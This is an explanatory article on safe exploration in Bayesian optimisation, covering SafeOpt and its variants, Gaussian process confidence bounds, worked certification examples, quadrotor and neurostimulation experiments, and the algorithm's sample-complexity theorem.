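# Safe exploration inside an expanding certified region

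## The problem of learning without an unsafe trial

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some trials would do unacceptable harm. It arises in machine learning and control engineering when an algorithm has to improve a robot, medical device or other real system by experimenting on it. One family of methods keeps a set of choices that are safe according to the data so far, tries only those choices, and uses each result to enlarge the set. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, does this for the settings of a device. For systems that move from state to state, related methods use Lyapunov functions to prove that the system returns to its target from anywhere in a certified region.

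Tuning the controller of a flying robot is a typical case. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) tuned the position controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor aircraft. The controller had two gains, numbers that set how strongly the vehicle reacts to position errors and to its own velocity. The starting gains, (−0.4, −0.4), kept the vehicle stable but performed poorly. Lower gains made it unstable, and positive gains were certain to crash it. Because the on-board controller was proprietary, the experimenters had no model from which to compute good gains and had to find them in flight. In each trial the vehicle moved one metre sideways, and five seconds of recorded flight gave a score. After 30 trials the algorithm had found gains with a fast, smooth response, and no trial had scored below the experimenters'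 safety limit.

Electrical stimulation of the nervous system poses the same problem, with a patient at risk instead of an aircraft. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, point out that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that sensitivity differs between patients, so a fixed table of safe settings is not enough. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, ran 564 stimulation trials over ten weeks with a tetraplegic patient to find electrode patterns that would help the patient grip. Their algorithm, a variant of SafeOpt, tried no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials it was finding patterns that outperformed the physician's best choice.

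### The formal problem

Let D be the set of available choices and f an unknown function that gives each choice x a value. At step t the learner picks a choice x_t and receives a noisy measurement, y_t = f(x_t) + n_t. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, ask for the choice with the largest f(x), under the condition that

f(x_t) ≥ h for every step t,

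where h is the safety threshold. The condition binds every trial along the way as well as the final answer. Since f is unknown, the learner does not know at the start which choices satisfy it.

In this version, a single quantity serves as both the reward and the measure of safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) describes a quadrotor experiment in which this failed. The experimenters scored a more elaborate controller by its tracking error alone and set the safety threshold on that score. Aggressive settings counted as safe because they track a target closely, but they also amplify sensor noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. The paper therefore measures safety separately. Its algorithm maximises f(x) while keeping g(x_t) ≥ 0 at every step, with one function g for each thing that must not happen. When the experimenters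 added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the vehicle's angular velocity, the algorithm stopped expanding the certified region before it broke the limit. People must still choose g, and the algorithm does not protect against harms that g does not measure.

### Gaussian processes and confidence bounds

To judge a choice that nobody has tried, the learner needs a model that carries over what it has measured elsewhere and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Most of this literature uses a Gaussian process, which treats the values of f at different choices as random variables with a joint normal distribution. A function k(x, x′), the kernel, sets how strongly the values at x and x′ go together; for the usual kernels this is strong for neighbours and weak for distant choices. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the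 standard formulas for the estimate μ(x) and its variance σ²(x) after a set of measurements y:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here v is the variance of the measurement noise, I is the identity matrix, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of tried choices, and k(x) holds those between x and each tried choice. The lower and upper confidence bounds are μ(x) − βσ(x) and μ(x) + βσ(x). The factor β sets their width (some authors write √β instead).

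A small example shows the bounds at work. Take a stimulator with six settings, 0 to 5, and a threshold h = 0. Let the kernel be exp(−(x − x′)²/8), the noise variance 0.01, and β = 2, the value in the quadrotor experiments. Before any trial the estimate is 0 at every setting and the bounds are −2 and 2, so the model certifies nothing. Suppose, however, that clinicians already know setting 0 to be safe, and that a first trial there gives a reading of 1.5. With one reading the formulas shrink to μ(x) = 1.5·k(x, 0)/1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, 0)²/1.01, which gives:

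| Setting | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.35 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.69 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 0.48 | −1.41 | 2.37 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −1.78 | 2.18 |
| 5 | 0.07 | −1.93 | 2.06 |

Settings 0 and 1 have lower bounds above the threshold. They make up the certified safe set, although nobody has yet tried setting 1.

### Why optimism breaks the constraint and pessimism stands still

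Ordinary Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to search for the best value of an unknown function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate. The search is optimistic. Its standard algorithm, GP-UCB, which Srinivas and colleagues analysed, tries the choice with the highest upper bound at each step. Either the value there is high, or the measurement lowers the bound and the search moves on. In the example, GP-UCB immediately tries setting 2, which has an upper bound of 2.50 but a lower bound well under the threshold.

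GP-UCB is a sound rule for bringing the total reward over a long run close to its maximum, because later trials can make up for a bad one. They cannot do so if the bad trial wrecks the aircraft. Berkenkamp and colleagues calculated that GP-UCB would have begun with the gains (0.1, 0.1) on the quadrotor, because the model was most uncertain there, and those gains make the vehicle unstable.

Sui and colleagues compared GP-UCB with SafeOpt in 2015 on recorded data, so violations harmed nobody. One data set recorded how the muscles of rats with spinal injuries responded to 351 stimulations. GP-UCB soon chose configurations below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt explored a large share of the configurations it could safely reach. Another data set contained film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, GP-UCB's search for information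 soon led it to recommend *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, its fourth suggestion, which the user had rated below the threshold. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold.

Pessimism means judging a choice by its lower bound, the worst value still plausible. This is the right test of safety but a useless rule for deciding what to try next. In the example, setting 0 has the highest lower bound, so a wholly pessimistic learner tries it again. If the readings stay near 1.5, no number of repetitions lifts the lower bound of setting 1 above about 0.38, or that of setting 2 above the threshold. The learner keeps measuring setting 0 more precisely without ever certifying another setting.

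The solution is to use pessimism to decide what the learner may try and optimism to decide which of those options is worth trying. In the example, the learner therefore tries setting 1, which has the higher upper bound of the two certified settings. If the reading there is 1.4, the lower bound of setting 2 rises from −0.69 to 0.35 and setting 2 joins the certified set. If the reading is 0.6, the estimate for setting 2 drops to −0.15 and it stays off limits. In that second case, the setting GP-UCB chose would probably have violated the threshold, and the cautious learner finds this out from a safe trial.

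Optimism about reward alone is not quite enough, however. Sui and colleagues also tested a rule that picks the certified choice with the highest upper bound. Its choices almost always met the threshold, but on some of their synthetic functions it got stuck at a local optimum. The choices at the edge of the certified set had low rewards there, so the rule did not select them, even though measuring them was the only way to extend the set. SafeOpt therefore also treats a choice as worth trying when measuring it might certify others.

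### What the learner must know in advance

The example relied on two pieces of prior knowledge: a setting known to be safe, and a kernel that relates neighbouring settings to each other. Every method needs some form of both.

The seed set contains the choices known to be safe before learning starts. Without one, the first trial might be unsafe, since the bounds are equally wide everywhere. Sui and colleagues make this point about the usual prior with mean zero. A prior that placed some choice well above the threshold would also work, but it would amount to a seed set. In practice, the seed set comes from a simulation, therapies that doctors have already studied, or a controller that works badly but does not crash.

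The seed must also score above the threshold by some margin. Berkenkamp and colleagues could not set the quadrotor's threshold equal to the score of its first controller, because the algorithm could not then have certified any neighbour.

Smoothness lets us use measurements of tried choices to draw conclusions about untried ones. If f could jump arbitrarily from one choice to the next, then however many choices we had measured, one function that fits all the data would be safe at the next choice, and another that fits equally well would be disastrous there.

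The simplest smoothness assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast f changes per unit of distance d:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

If f(x) is at least 1.29 and L = 1, a choice one unit away has a value of at least 0.29 and is safe, while a choice two units away could have a value as low as −0.71. The seed's value must exceed h by a margin because, by the same inequality, if it is exactly h, the guaranteed value of every other choice is below h.

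Confidence bounds from a Gaussian process also need an assumption about f. One option is to assume that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, in which case the bounds follow from the model. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, stress that SafeOpt's guarantee instead treats f as a fixed but unknown function, so chance enters only through the data, for instance through measurement noise. The guarantee then needs a limit on how irregular f can be, usually a bound B on its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Roughly, each kernel has a family of functions that can be built by adding up bumps of the kernel's shape, and the norm measures how much building a function takes. A gentle hill has a small norm, while a function with steep, narrow spikes has a large one, if it belongs to the family at all. A larger B makes the confidence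 bounds wider, and if an engineer sets B too low, the bounds may be too narrow to contain f.

The bounds must also hold for all choices and all steps at once, because small risks add up over many trials. If each of 564 trials carried an independent one per cent risk of a violation, the chance of getting through all of them without one would be about a third of one per cent. SafeOpt needs a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies between its bounds at every x in D and at every step t. Fiedler and colleagues report that practical implementations have used rules of thumb for β instead. The fixed β = 2 on the quadrotor is one of these, so its 30 flights without a violation are encouraging evidence about one vehicle but are not covered by the theorem's guarantee.

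### Three meanings of a safety requirement

Researchers use the word "safe" for requirements that differ greatly in strength, and *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) separates them in its survey of earlier work. SafeOpt and its relatives require that, with high probability, every trial is safe. The allowed failure probability δ covers the whole run, so with δ = 0.05 there is at most a 5% chance that any trial in the run is unsafe.

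A weaker requirement lets the learner violate the constraint, provided that the total or expected harm from its violations stays within a limit. This works well for wear, fines or mild discomfort but poorly for catastrophes, because expected harm is an average over possible runs. A one per cent chance of a loss of 100 has the same expected harm as a certain loss of 1. Berkenkamp and colleagues contrast their work with a 2017 policy-search method whose guarantees hold only in expectation.

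The weakest safety requirement applies only to the final answer. Constrained Bayesian optimisation, as Gelbart, Snoek and Adams formulated it in 2014, looks for the best choice that satisfies a constraint but may violate it any number of times during the search, which is reasonable in a simulator. Tightening such a method afterwards does not easily make it safe. When Sui and colleagues required a constrained method to be safe on every trial, by dividing a total failure probability of 0.1 among all its steps, it became so cautious that it missed the best choice on their synthetic test.

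Some methods fall between these categories. Wei and colleagues require each trial to be safe with a chosen probability, and when that probability is below one half, their algorithm accepts choices based on the upper bound. They relax the standard because strict methods can stall when there are many parameters. On their test function with 1,000 inputs, SafeOpt never expanded beyond its starting points. They then ran 504 stimulation trials with a paraplegic patient over a month, within a range of settings that clinical knowledge had already narrowed. Three of the settings proved unsafe, causing large leg movements but no pain or injury. A clinician working to a budget of unsafe trials might well accept that result, but any one of those settings would have violated the every-trial requirement.

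## How SafeOpt grows a certified safe set

SafeOpt works on a finite list of choices. In each cycle, it updates its confidence bounds, recomputes the certified safe set, and picks one choice from that set to measure. The user supplies the list D, a Gaussian process with its kernel and noise level, a Lipschitz constant L, a seed set S₀ and the threshold h. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that this is still the most popular way to identify safe choices. Other methods differ mainly in how they compute the safe set and how they explore it.

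### One round of the algorithm

At the start, SafeOpt gives each seed choice the interval from h to infinity, because the user vouches for its safety and nothing more. Every other choice gets the whole real line. After each measurement the Gaussian process supplies a fresh interval,

Q_t(x) = [μ(x) − βσ(x), μ(x) + βσ(x)],

and SafeOpt keeps only the part of it that agrees with all earlier intervals:

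C_t(x) = C_{t−1}(x) ∩ Q_t(x).

The lower end of C_t(x) is the lower bound l_t(x), and the upper end is the upper bound u_t(x).

SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the earlier ones because a new interval can be wider than an old one, for instance when β grows with the number of steps. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), which presents a related algorithm, explains that with the intersection, lower bounds can only rise and upper bounds can only fall, so the certified set never shrinks. The drawback is that if an interval ever misses the true value, every later intersection misses it too, and no further data can correct the error.

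Next comes the certified safe set:

S_t = { x′ in D : l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S_{t−1} }.

SafeOpt applies this rule by starting from a certified choice x and taking the lowest value at x that the data allow. It then calculates how low the function could be at other choices if it fell away from x as steeply as the Lipschitz constant L allows. Any choice that would still meet the threshold joins the set. SafeOpt uses the Gaussian process only for values inside the certified set, and uses the Lipschitz constant to certify choices outside it.

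Most certified choices are not worth a trial, so SafeOpt forms two shortlists. The possible maximisers are the certified choices that might still turn out to be the best:

M_t = { x in S_t : u_t(x) ≥ the largest l_t(x′) in S_t }.

A choice drops out of M when even its upper bound is below a value that some other certified choice almost certainly reaches. The expanders are the certified choices that might extend the set:

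G_t = { x in S_t : u_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside S_t }.

This is the formula for S with the upper bound in place of the lower one. It holds when x would certify a new choice if x's value were as high as the data allow. Expanders tend to lie near the edge of the certified set, since a choice deep inside it is far from anything uncertified.

SafeOpt uses the lower bounds to determine which points it may try, and the upper bounds to pick the candidates among them, which make up M ∪ G. It then measures the most uncertain candidate, the one with the widest interval u_t(x) − l_t(x), which need not be the one with the highest upper bound.

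Picking the widest interval forces progress. Repeated measurements of an expander narrow its interval until either the lower bound is high enough to certify a neighbour or the upper bound is too low for the choice to count as an expander. Narrowing the interval of a possible maximiser likewise confirms it or removes it. Sui and colleagues base their convergence theorem on this observation. They divide a run into stages. Within a stage, the certified set stays the same, sometimes for many measurements, while M and G shrink. When new choices join the certified set, M and G may grow again.

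The algorithm has no built-in stopping rule. A user who wants accuracy ε can stop when the interval for every choice in M and G is at most ε wide, and then take the certified choice with the highest lower bound.

### A run on eight settings

Consider a device with eight settings and these true values, which the learner does not know:

| Setting | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
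| Value | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The threshold is 0, so every setting is in fact safe, and the best one is 3.5. The learner knows that L = 1 and that setting 0 is safe. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose measurements have no noise and the intervals come from L alone instead of a Gaussian process. A reading of 1.0 at setting 0 then puts the value at setting 0.5 between 0.5 and 1.5, and the value at setting 1.0 between 0 and 2.

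| Round | Setting tried | Reading | Certified afterwards | Possible maximisers | Expanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 to 1.0 | 0, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 to 1.5 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0 to 1.5 | 0, 0.5 | none |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 | none |

In round 2, SafeOpt skips setting 0.5 and measures setting 1.0, which has the wider interval. The reading of 0.6 certifies everything up to 1.6, which adds setting 1.5. That setting could have a value as high as 1.1, which would certify settings up to 2.6, so it is an expander and SafeOpt measures it next. The reading is only 0.4, which certifies everything up to 1.9 but adds no new setting, because the device has none between 1.5 and 2.0.

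Expansion ends there. SafeOpt uses one more trial to rule out setting 0.5 as the maximum, then settles on setting 0, with a value of 1.0, without ever trying setting 3.5. A function consistent with L and all four readings could be as low as −0.1 at setting 2.0, so the halt is not a fault in the selection rule.

A tighter constant helps only a little. The steepest slope between neighbouring settings is 0.8, so L = 0.8 is the smallest valid constant for this function. With that constant, the reading of 0.4 is just enough to certify setting 2.0. The reading there is 0.3, which certifies nothing beyond 2.375, so the run halts again, one setting further on.

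### Safe-UCB and the neglected edge

Sui and colleagues call the simpler rule mentioned earlier Safe-UCB. It always measures the certified choice with the highest upper bound. It certifies choices as SafeOpt does but does not use expanders.

Safe-UCB gets stuck on a finer version of the device, which adds a setting halfway between each pair of neighbours, with a value halfway between theirs. For example, setting 0.25 has the value 0.9 and setting 1.75 has the value 0.35. Safe-UCB starts with settings 0, 1.0 and 0.25, and then tries 0.5 and 1.5, which have equal upper bounds. The reading of 0.4 at setting 1.5 certifies setting 1.75. But the value at 1.75 can be at most 0.65, while setting 0 is known to give 1.0. Safe-UCB therefore chooses setting 0 from then on and gains no new information.

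SafeOpt measures setting 1.75 because it is an expander. The reading of 0.35 certifies setting 2.0, and the reading of 0.3 at 2.0 certifies 2.25. Beyond that point the values rise and each reading certifies more than the last, until the certified set includes setting 3.5, where SafeOpt finds a value of 1.5. To get there, it had to measure settings that could not themselves be the best.

### The experiments of 2015

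Sui and colleagues first tested the algorithms on functions that met their assumptions. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50 by 50 grid of possible choices. For each function, they ran each algorithm for 100 measurements from each of 100 random safe starting points. They estimated L from the gradients of several functions drawn from the same process.

Their score was the gap between the best value found so far and the best value in the reachable set, which contains every point that could ever be certified from the starting point. On average, SafeOpt closed more of this gap than Safe-UCB, which got stuck in some runs. The unconstrained rule GP-UCB had a negative gap because it searched the whole grid and found better values than any in the reachable set, but a number of its samples were unsafe. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB were both very unlikely to sample below the threshold.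 Since the model was correct by construction, these results are evidence that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often the assumptions hold in practice.

The film data were a harder test of the model. They consisted of MovieLens ratings covering 1,682 films and 943 users. The experimenters used ratings from one group of users to compute 20 numbers describing each film, and a distribution of how strongly users respond to each of the 20 qualities. For a new user, these gave a Gaussian process that treats films as similar when other people's ratings of them follow similar patterns. The algorithms could recommend only films the user had rated, so that a true rating was always available as the measurement. Each run lasted up to 300 recommendations.

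In one version of the test, a run ended at the first film below the threshold, and GP-UCB's runs ended considerably sooner than the others. In another version, runs continued past such films, and GP-UCB recommended almost every film in the reachable set, but with a lower average rating. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than Safe-UCB because it explores the edge of the safe set more. Both recommended a film below the threshold, but only rarely. Ratings run only from 1 to 5 and all three algorithms soon found a top-rated film, so the search for the best film was too easy to distinguish them.

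For the spinal data, the experimenters described each electrode configuration by four numbers giving the positions of the cathode and the anode. They scored each of the 351 recorded stimulations of rats, which covered 126 configurations, by the muscle activity it triggered. As with the films, the average response to the configurations SafeOpt chose was very close to the average for Safe-UCB, and both were clearly better than GP-UCB's. So on real data the clear gain came from certification, while adding expanders made little difference. The experimenters had also fitted the kernel to these recorded stimulations, an advantage that a clinician starting with a new patient would not have.

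### Certifying with the Gaussian process alone

The Lipschitz constant is the hardest of SafeOpt's inputs to supply. If it is too high, the region grows slowly or not at all, and if it is too low, the algorithm may try something unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that the kernel already encodes a smoothness assumption, and that engineers find a kernel easier to specify than a Lipschitz constant on its own.

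Sui and colleagues had proposed a partial remedy in 2015. In their variant a new choice x′ joins the set if either test succeeds:

max { l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′), l_t(x′) } ≥ h.

The second term is the Gaussian process's lower bound at x′. This version expands more aggressively and depends less on L, although its theorem allows for more measurements. In practice, according to the paper, a user can set L to infinity, so that only the Gaussian process certifies new points.

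The quadrotor experiments used that option. Their certified set contains every choice with a lower bound at or above the threshold,

S_n = S₀ ∪ { x in D : l_n(x) ≥ h },

and the bounds come straight from the latest model, without intersection. A choice can therefore leave the set again if new readings lower its estimate.

The expander test also has to change, because its original form needs L. The new test adds a hypothetical measurement at x, exactly equal to the upper bound there, and recomputes the model. If the updated model would certify at least one new choice, x is an expander.

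In the six-setting stimulator example described earlier, settings 0 and 1 are certified after the first reading of 1.5 at setting 0. An imaginary reading at setting 1 equal to its upper bound of 2.27 would raise the lower bound of setting 2 from −0.69 to 1.77 and that of setting 3 from −1.41 to 0.50, enough to certify both. Setting 1 is therefore an expander with a count of two. An imaginary reading at setting 0 equal to its upper bound of 1.68 would leave the lower bound of setting 2 at about −0.57, too low to certify it. Setting 0 is therefore not an expander, consistent with the earlier finding that repeated trials there never certify setting 2.

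This test is slow because it requires a new model for every candidate. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid most of the work by checking only candidates whose intervals are wider than every possible maximiser's. They start with the widest and stop at the first expander, since the algorithm would select that one anyway.

The change also weakens the theory. With valid confidence bounds, every trial is still safe with the stated probability. This is easy to prove because the algorithm only tries members of the seed set or choices whose lower bounds meet the threshold. But Berkenkamp and colleagues find it difficult to prove that the algorithm eventually explores everything it could safely reach.

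Practitioners have largely used the simpler version. The SafeOpt software package defaults to no Lipschitz constant and β = 2. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) likewise defines expanders as points that would enlarge the safe set if added to the Gaussian process. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) instead keeps the original form of the expander test but replaces L·d(x, x′) with the function's RKHS norm times a distance computed from the kernel. The confidence intervals already require a bound B on that norm, so the user has one fewer quantity to guess.

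All of these changes still require a finite list of points. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, object that most methods of this kind divide the domain into discrete points and cannot be extended directly to continuous domains. A grid with 100 values per parameter has 10,000 points for two parameters and 100 million for four.

### Several constraints at once

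Berkenkamp and colleagues developed SafeOpt-MC (multiple constraints), a version of SafeOpt that measures safety separately from reward. It models the reward f and every safety function g_1, …, g_q, and each trial returns a noisy measurement of all of them. One Gaussian process can model all these functions if it takes the function's index as an extra input. The kernel can then correlate the functions, so that a measurement of the reward also provides information about safety.

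A choice must pass the test for every constraint before it joins the certified set:

S_n = { x′ in D : for every i, some x in S_{n−1} has l_i(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 }.

The supporting choice x may differ between constraints. For example, one neighbour may show that the new setting keeps the aircraft close enough to its path, while another shows that the aircraft will not spin too fast.

The possible maximisers depend only on the bounds for f. Expanders depend on the safety functions. In SafeOpt-MC, x is an expander if an optimistic value of at least one g_i at x would satisfy that function's test at some uncertified choice. This is weaker than certification, which requires every constraint to pass. The algorithm can therefore use trials at an edge of the certified region where one constraint has slack but another prevents expansion.

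Finally, SafeOpt-MC compares interval widths across all the functions and measures the candidate with the widest interval. This comparison only makes sense if the functions have similar scales. If one g is in radians per second and another in centimetres, SafeOpt-MC spends most of the trials on the function with the larger numbers. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or dividing each width by that function's prior spread under the model.

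### Four experiments on a quadrotor

In their quadrotor experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues used overhead cameras to measure the vehicle's position and attitude. Each experiment tuned two parameters and used only the Gaussian process to certify settings as safe. The computation took well under a second per trial on an ordinary laptop, so the flights could follow one another without human intervention.

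The first experiment was the two-gain search described in the opening section. Berkenkamp and colleagues let each gain range from −0.6 to 0.1 and divided this space into a grid of 10,000 pairs. They deliberately included positive gains, which an engineer would normally exclude. The score combined position error, velocity, pitch angle, angular velocity and control effort over 350 time steps. The safety limit excluded gains that performed significantly worse than the starting pair.

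They used a kernel that allows fairly rough functions, with a length scale of 0.05, meaning that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could alter the performance greatly. They fixed these values before the first flight and did not refit them. A kernel refitted to data that the algorithm itself has selected may give intervals that miss the true function, and the safety of every flight depended on those intervals.

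The first three of the 30 flights tested gains close to the starting ones and established a small safe region around them. The algorithm then spaced its trials more widely as it expanded this region, and finally sampled densely around the best gains. The wide spacing arose because the selection rule favours wide intervals, which are usually found at the edge of the certified set, far from earlier trials.

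In the second experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the control law involved in the crash described earlier. It had two parameters: a time constant, which sets how quickly the vehicle should respond, and a damping ratio, which limits overshoot. They started from a time constant of 0.9 and a damping ratio of 0.8, and scored each one-metre step by its average tracking error. By the time of the crash, the algorithm had classified time constants down to 0.3 as safe.

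The limit on angular velocity was 0.5 radians per second, and the manoeuvre was hard to perform at all below 0.4 radians per second, so the safety function was usually less than 0.1 above its threshold. With so little room, the algorithm tried higher damping ratios instead of continuing towards faster responses. The higher damping kept the angular velocity down, which made slightly smaller time constants safe. The best certified settings combined a short time constant with high damping, and a search that changed only the time constant would have missed them.

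The third experiment used the same control law to follow a circle of one metre radius at one metre per second. The vehicle had to keep its average tracking error below 0.2 metres and its angular velocity below 0.5 radians per second. With the initial settings, it lagged behind the moving target and flew too small a circle. With the final settings, it followed the path much more closely, and no trial broke either limit.

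In the last experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues raised the speed. They treated speed as a context, a condition that affects the result but is not tuned. Through the kernel, they assumed that similar settings at similar speeds give similar results, so they could use flights at one metre per second to certify settings for slightly faster ones. In each trial they chose the highest speed at which the model could certify at least one setting.

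The vehicle reached 1.8 metres per second within its limits, and the best settings changed as it sped up. Short time constants worked best at low speed but became unsafe at high speed, because the vehicle could no longer keep up with the target. The safe region therefore moved as well as grew, so settings certified at one speed could not be assumed safe at another. The method also needs at least one certified setting in every context it encounters, and must stop and ask an expert if it has none.

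Other groups have since used SafeOpt and its variants on rotary drives, a pendulum, legged robots and more quadrotors, according to Stenger and colleagues. Most of them kept a constant β of 2 or 3. But Stenger and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Wischnewski and others that reported safety violations after a poor choice of the Gaussian process's settings.

Later work also found faster ways to tune such a vehicle than SafeOpt. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) compares it with two newer selection rules on two synthetic problems and a simulated quadcopter, with the quadcopter results averaged over 25 random starts. The newer rules matched or outperformed SafeOpt, even when it was given the true Lipschitz constants, and they violated no constraints. The paper attributes the difference partly to SafeOpt expanding the safe set in every direction, even where the data already rule out a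 better reward.

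## How many measurements the growth takes

A theorem limits how many measurements SafeOpt needs to find a nearly best choice among those it can safely reach. For typical values the limit is in the trillions, yet SafeOpt has tuned a quadrotor in 30 flights. Most of this gap comes from very wide confidence bounds and from the way the proof counts measurements.

### What the learner can reach

Because measurements are noisy, a learner can know f(x) only to within some accuracy ε. Sui and colleagues therefore ask what a learner could certify if it knew f to within ε on a set S of safe choices. Their one-step reachability operator gives the answer:

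R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x in D : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in S }.

This is SafeOpt's certification rule with the true value minus ε in place of the lower bound. Applying the operator n times gives everything reachable within n steps. On a finite list, the set eventually stops growing. The final set grown from the seed set S₀ is called the closure R̄_ε(S₀), or reachable set. The highest value of f in it is the ε-reachable maximum, f*_ε. Sui and colleagues measure SafeOpt against f*_ε because a learner that knows f only to within ε, and generalises only through L, can never certify anything outside the reachable set.

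A larger ε can put the best settings out of reach, as well as make the final answer less precise. In the finer version of the example device, which has 15 settings spaced 0.25 apart, expansion has to pass through setting 2.0, where the value is 0.3. With L = 1, certifying the next setting requires this value minus ε to be at least 0.25. If ε = 0.04, the difference is 0.26, so the reachable set contains all 15 settings and the reachable maximum is 1.5. If ε = 0.1, the difference is only 0.2, so expansion stops at setting 2.0 and the reachable maximum is 1.0.

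### The theorem

The theorem assumes that L is a valid Lipschitz constant, that B bounds the squared RKHS norm of f, that the noise is bounded and that the seed set is safe. The confidence scaling is

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ),

where γ, the information gain, is the most that t measurements can reveal about f. Let t* be the smallest whole number for which

t*/(βγ) ≥ C(|R| + 1)/ε², with C = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²).

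Here σ is the noise level, β and γ have their values at step t*, and |R| is the number of choices in R̄₀(S₀), the set a learner could reach if it knew f exactly on the choices it had certified. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial meets the safety threshold, and from step t* onwards the certified choice with the highest lower bound has a value within ε of f*_ε.

The safety guarantee applies from the first trial and does not depend on t*. On a finite list, γ grows only logarithmically with t, so t* always exists. The theorem guarantees nothing about the rewards earned along the way. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) distinguishes SafeOpt on this basis from algorithms that try to keep the total loss of reward small while they learn.

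### Where the size of the reachable set comes from

The proof follows the stages described earlier, within which the certified set stays the same. Berkenkamp and colleagues give it in full for the version with several constraints. Suppose a stage began at step t₀. SafeOpt always measures the candidate with the widest interval, and no new candidates appear during a stage, so at step t the widest interval is at most

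√( Cβγ/(t − t₀) ).

After about Cβγ/ε² measurements, no candidate has an interval wider than ε.

Suppose part of R̄_ε(S₀) is still uncertified at that point. Then some certified choice x has a true value high enough to certify a new choice even after we subtract ε. The upper bound at x is at least as high as the true value, so x is an expander. Its interval is no wider than ε, so its lower bound is at most ε below the true value, which is enough to certify the new choice and end the stage. So if nothing new joins the set, the learner has already certified all of R̄_ε(S₀). The possible maximisers also have intervals no wider than ε, so the recommended choice is within ε of the best.

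If the confidence bounds hold, the certified set never grows beyond R̄₀(S₀). Each stage before the last adds at least one choice, so in the worst case there could be |R| such stages, each taking Cβγ/ε² measurements. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for a last stage that adds nothing.

SafeOpt's certified region usually grows much faster than one choice per stage. On the eight-setting device, the first reading certified two new settings. If each of the 30 quadrotor flights had certified only one new pair of gains, they would have added 30 of the 10,000 pairs in the grid.

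The count is larger when the Gaussian process's own lower bound can also certify choices. The certified set may then grow beyond R̄₀(S₀), so Sui and colleagues have to replace |R| + 1 with |D|, the number of choices in the whole list, which would be 2,500 on the 50 by 50 grid of their synthetic experiments.

### The bound in numbers

Suppose the noise level is 0.1, the target accuracy ε is 0.1, the reachable set has 100 choices, δ = 0.05 and B = 1, and hold γ at 10. Then C is about 1.73, and the theorem requires

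t* ≥ 1.73 × 101 × 10 × β/0.01 ≈ 175,000 × β.

The original β depends on t*, and solving for both gives a β of about 1.1 × 10⁸ and a t* of about 2 × 10¹³. At one per second, that many measurements would take more than 600,000 years. Sui and colleagues used 100 measurements per run on their synthetic functions and at most 300 on the film ratings.

Even this figure is too low, because γ cannot stay at 10 over that many readings. If the prior variance is 1, t readings of a single choice give ½ log(1 + t/σ²) of information, which is 17.6 for 2 × 10¹³ readings.

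A later result by Chowdhury and Gopalan allows much narrower bounds. In the form that Berkenkamp and colleagues use, for a single function,

√β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)),

where B now bounds the norm instead of its square. With the same numbers √β is about 2.5, close to the 2 or 3 that experimenters usually choose, and t* falls to about 1.1 million. With γ at a more realistic 50 it would be about 14 million. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that the safety guarantee still holds if we replace γ in this formula with the information that the measurements so far have actually provided, which can narrow the bounds further.

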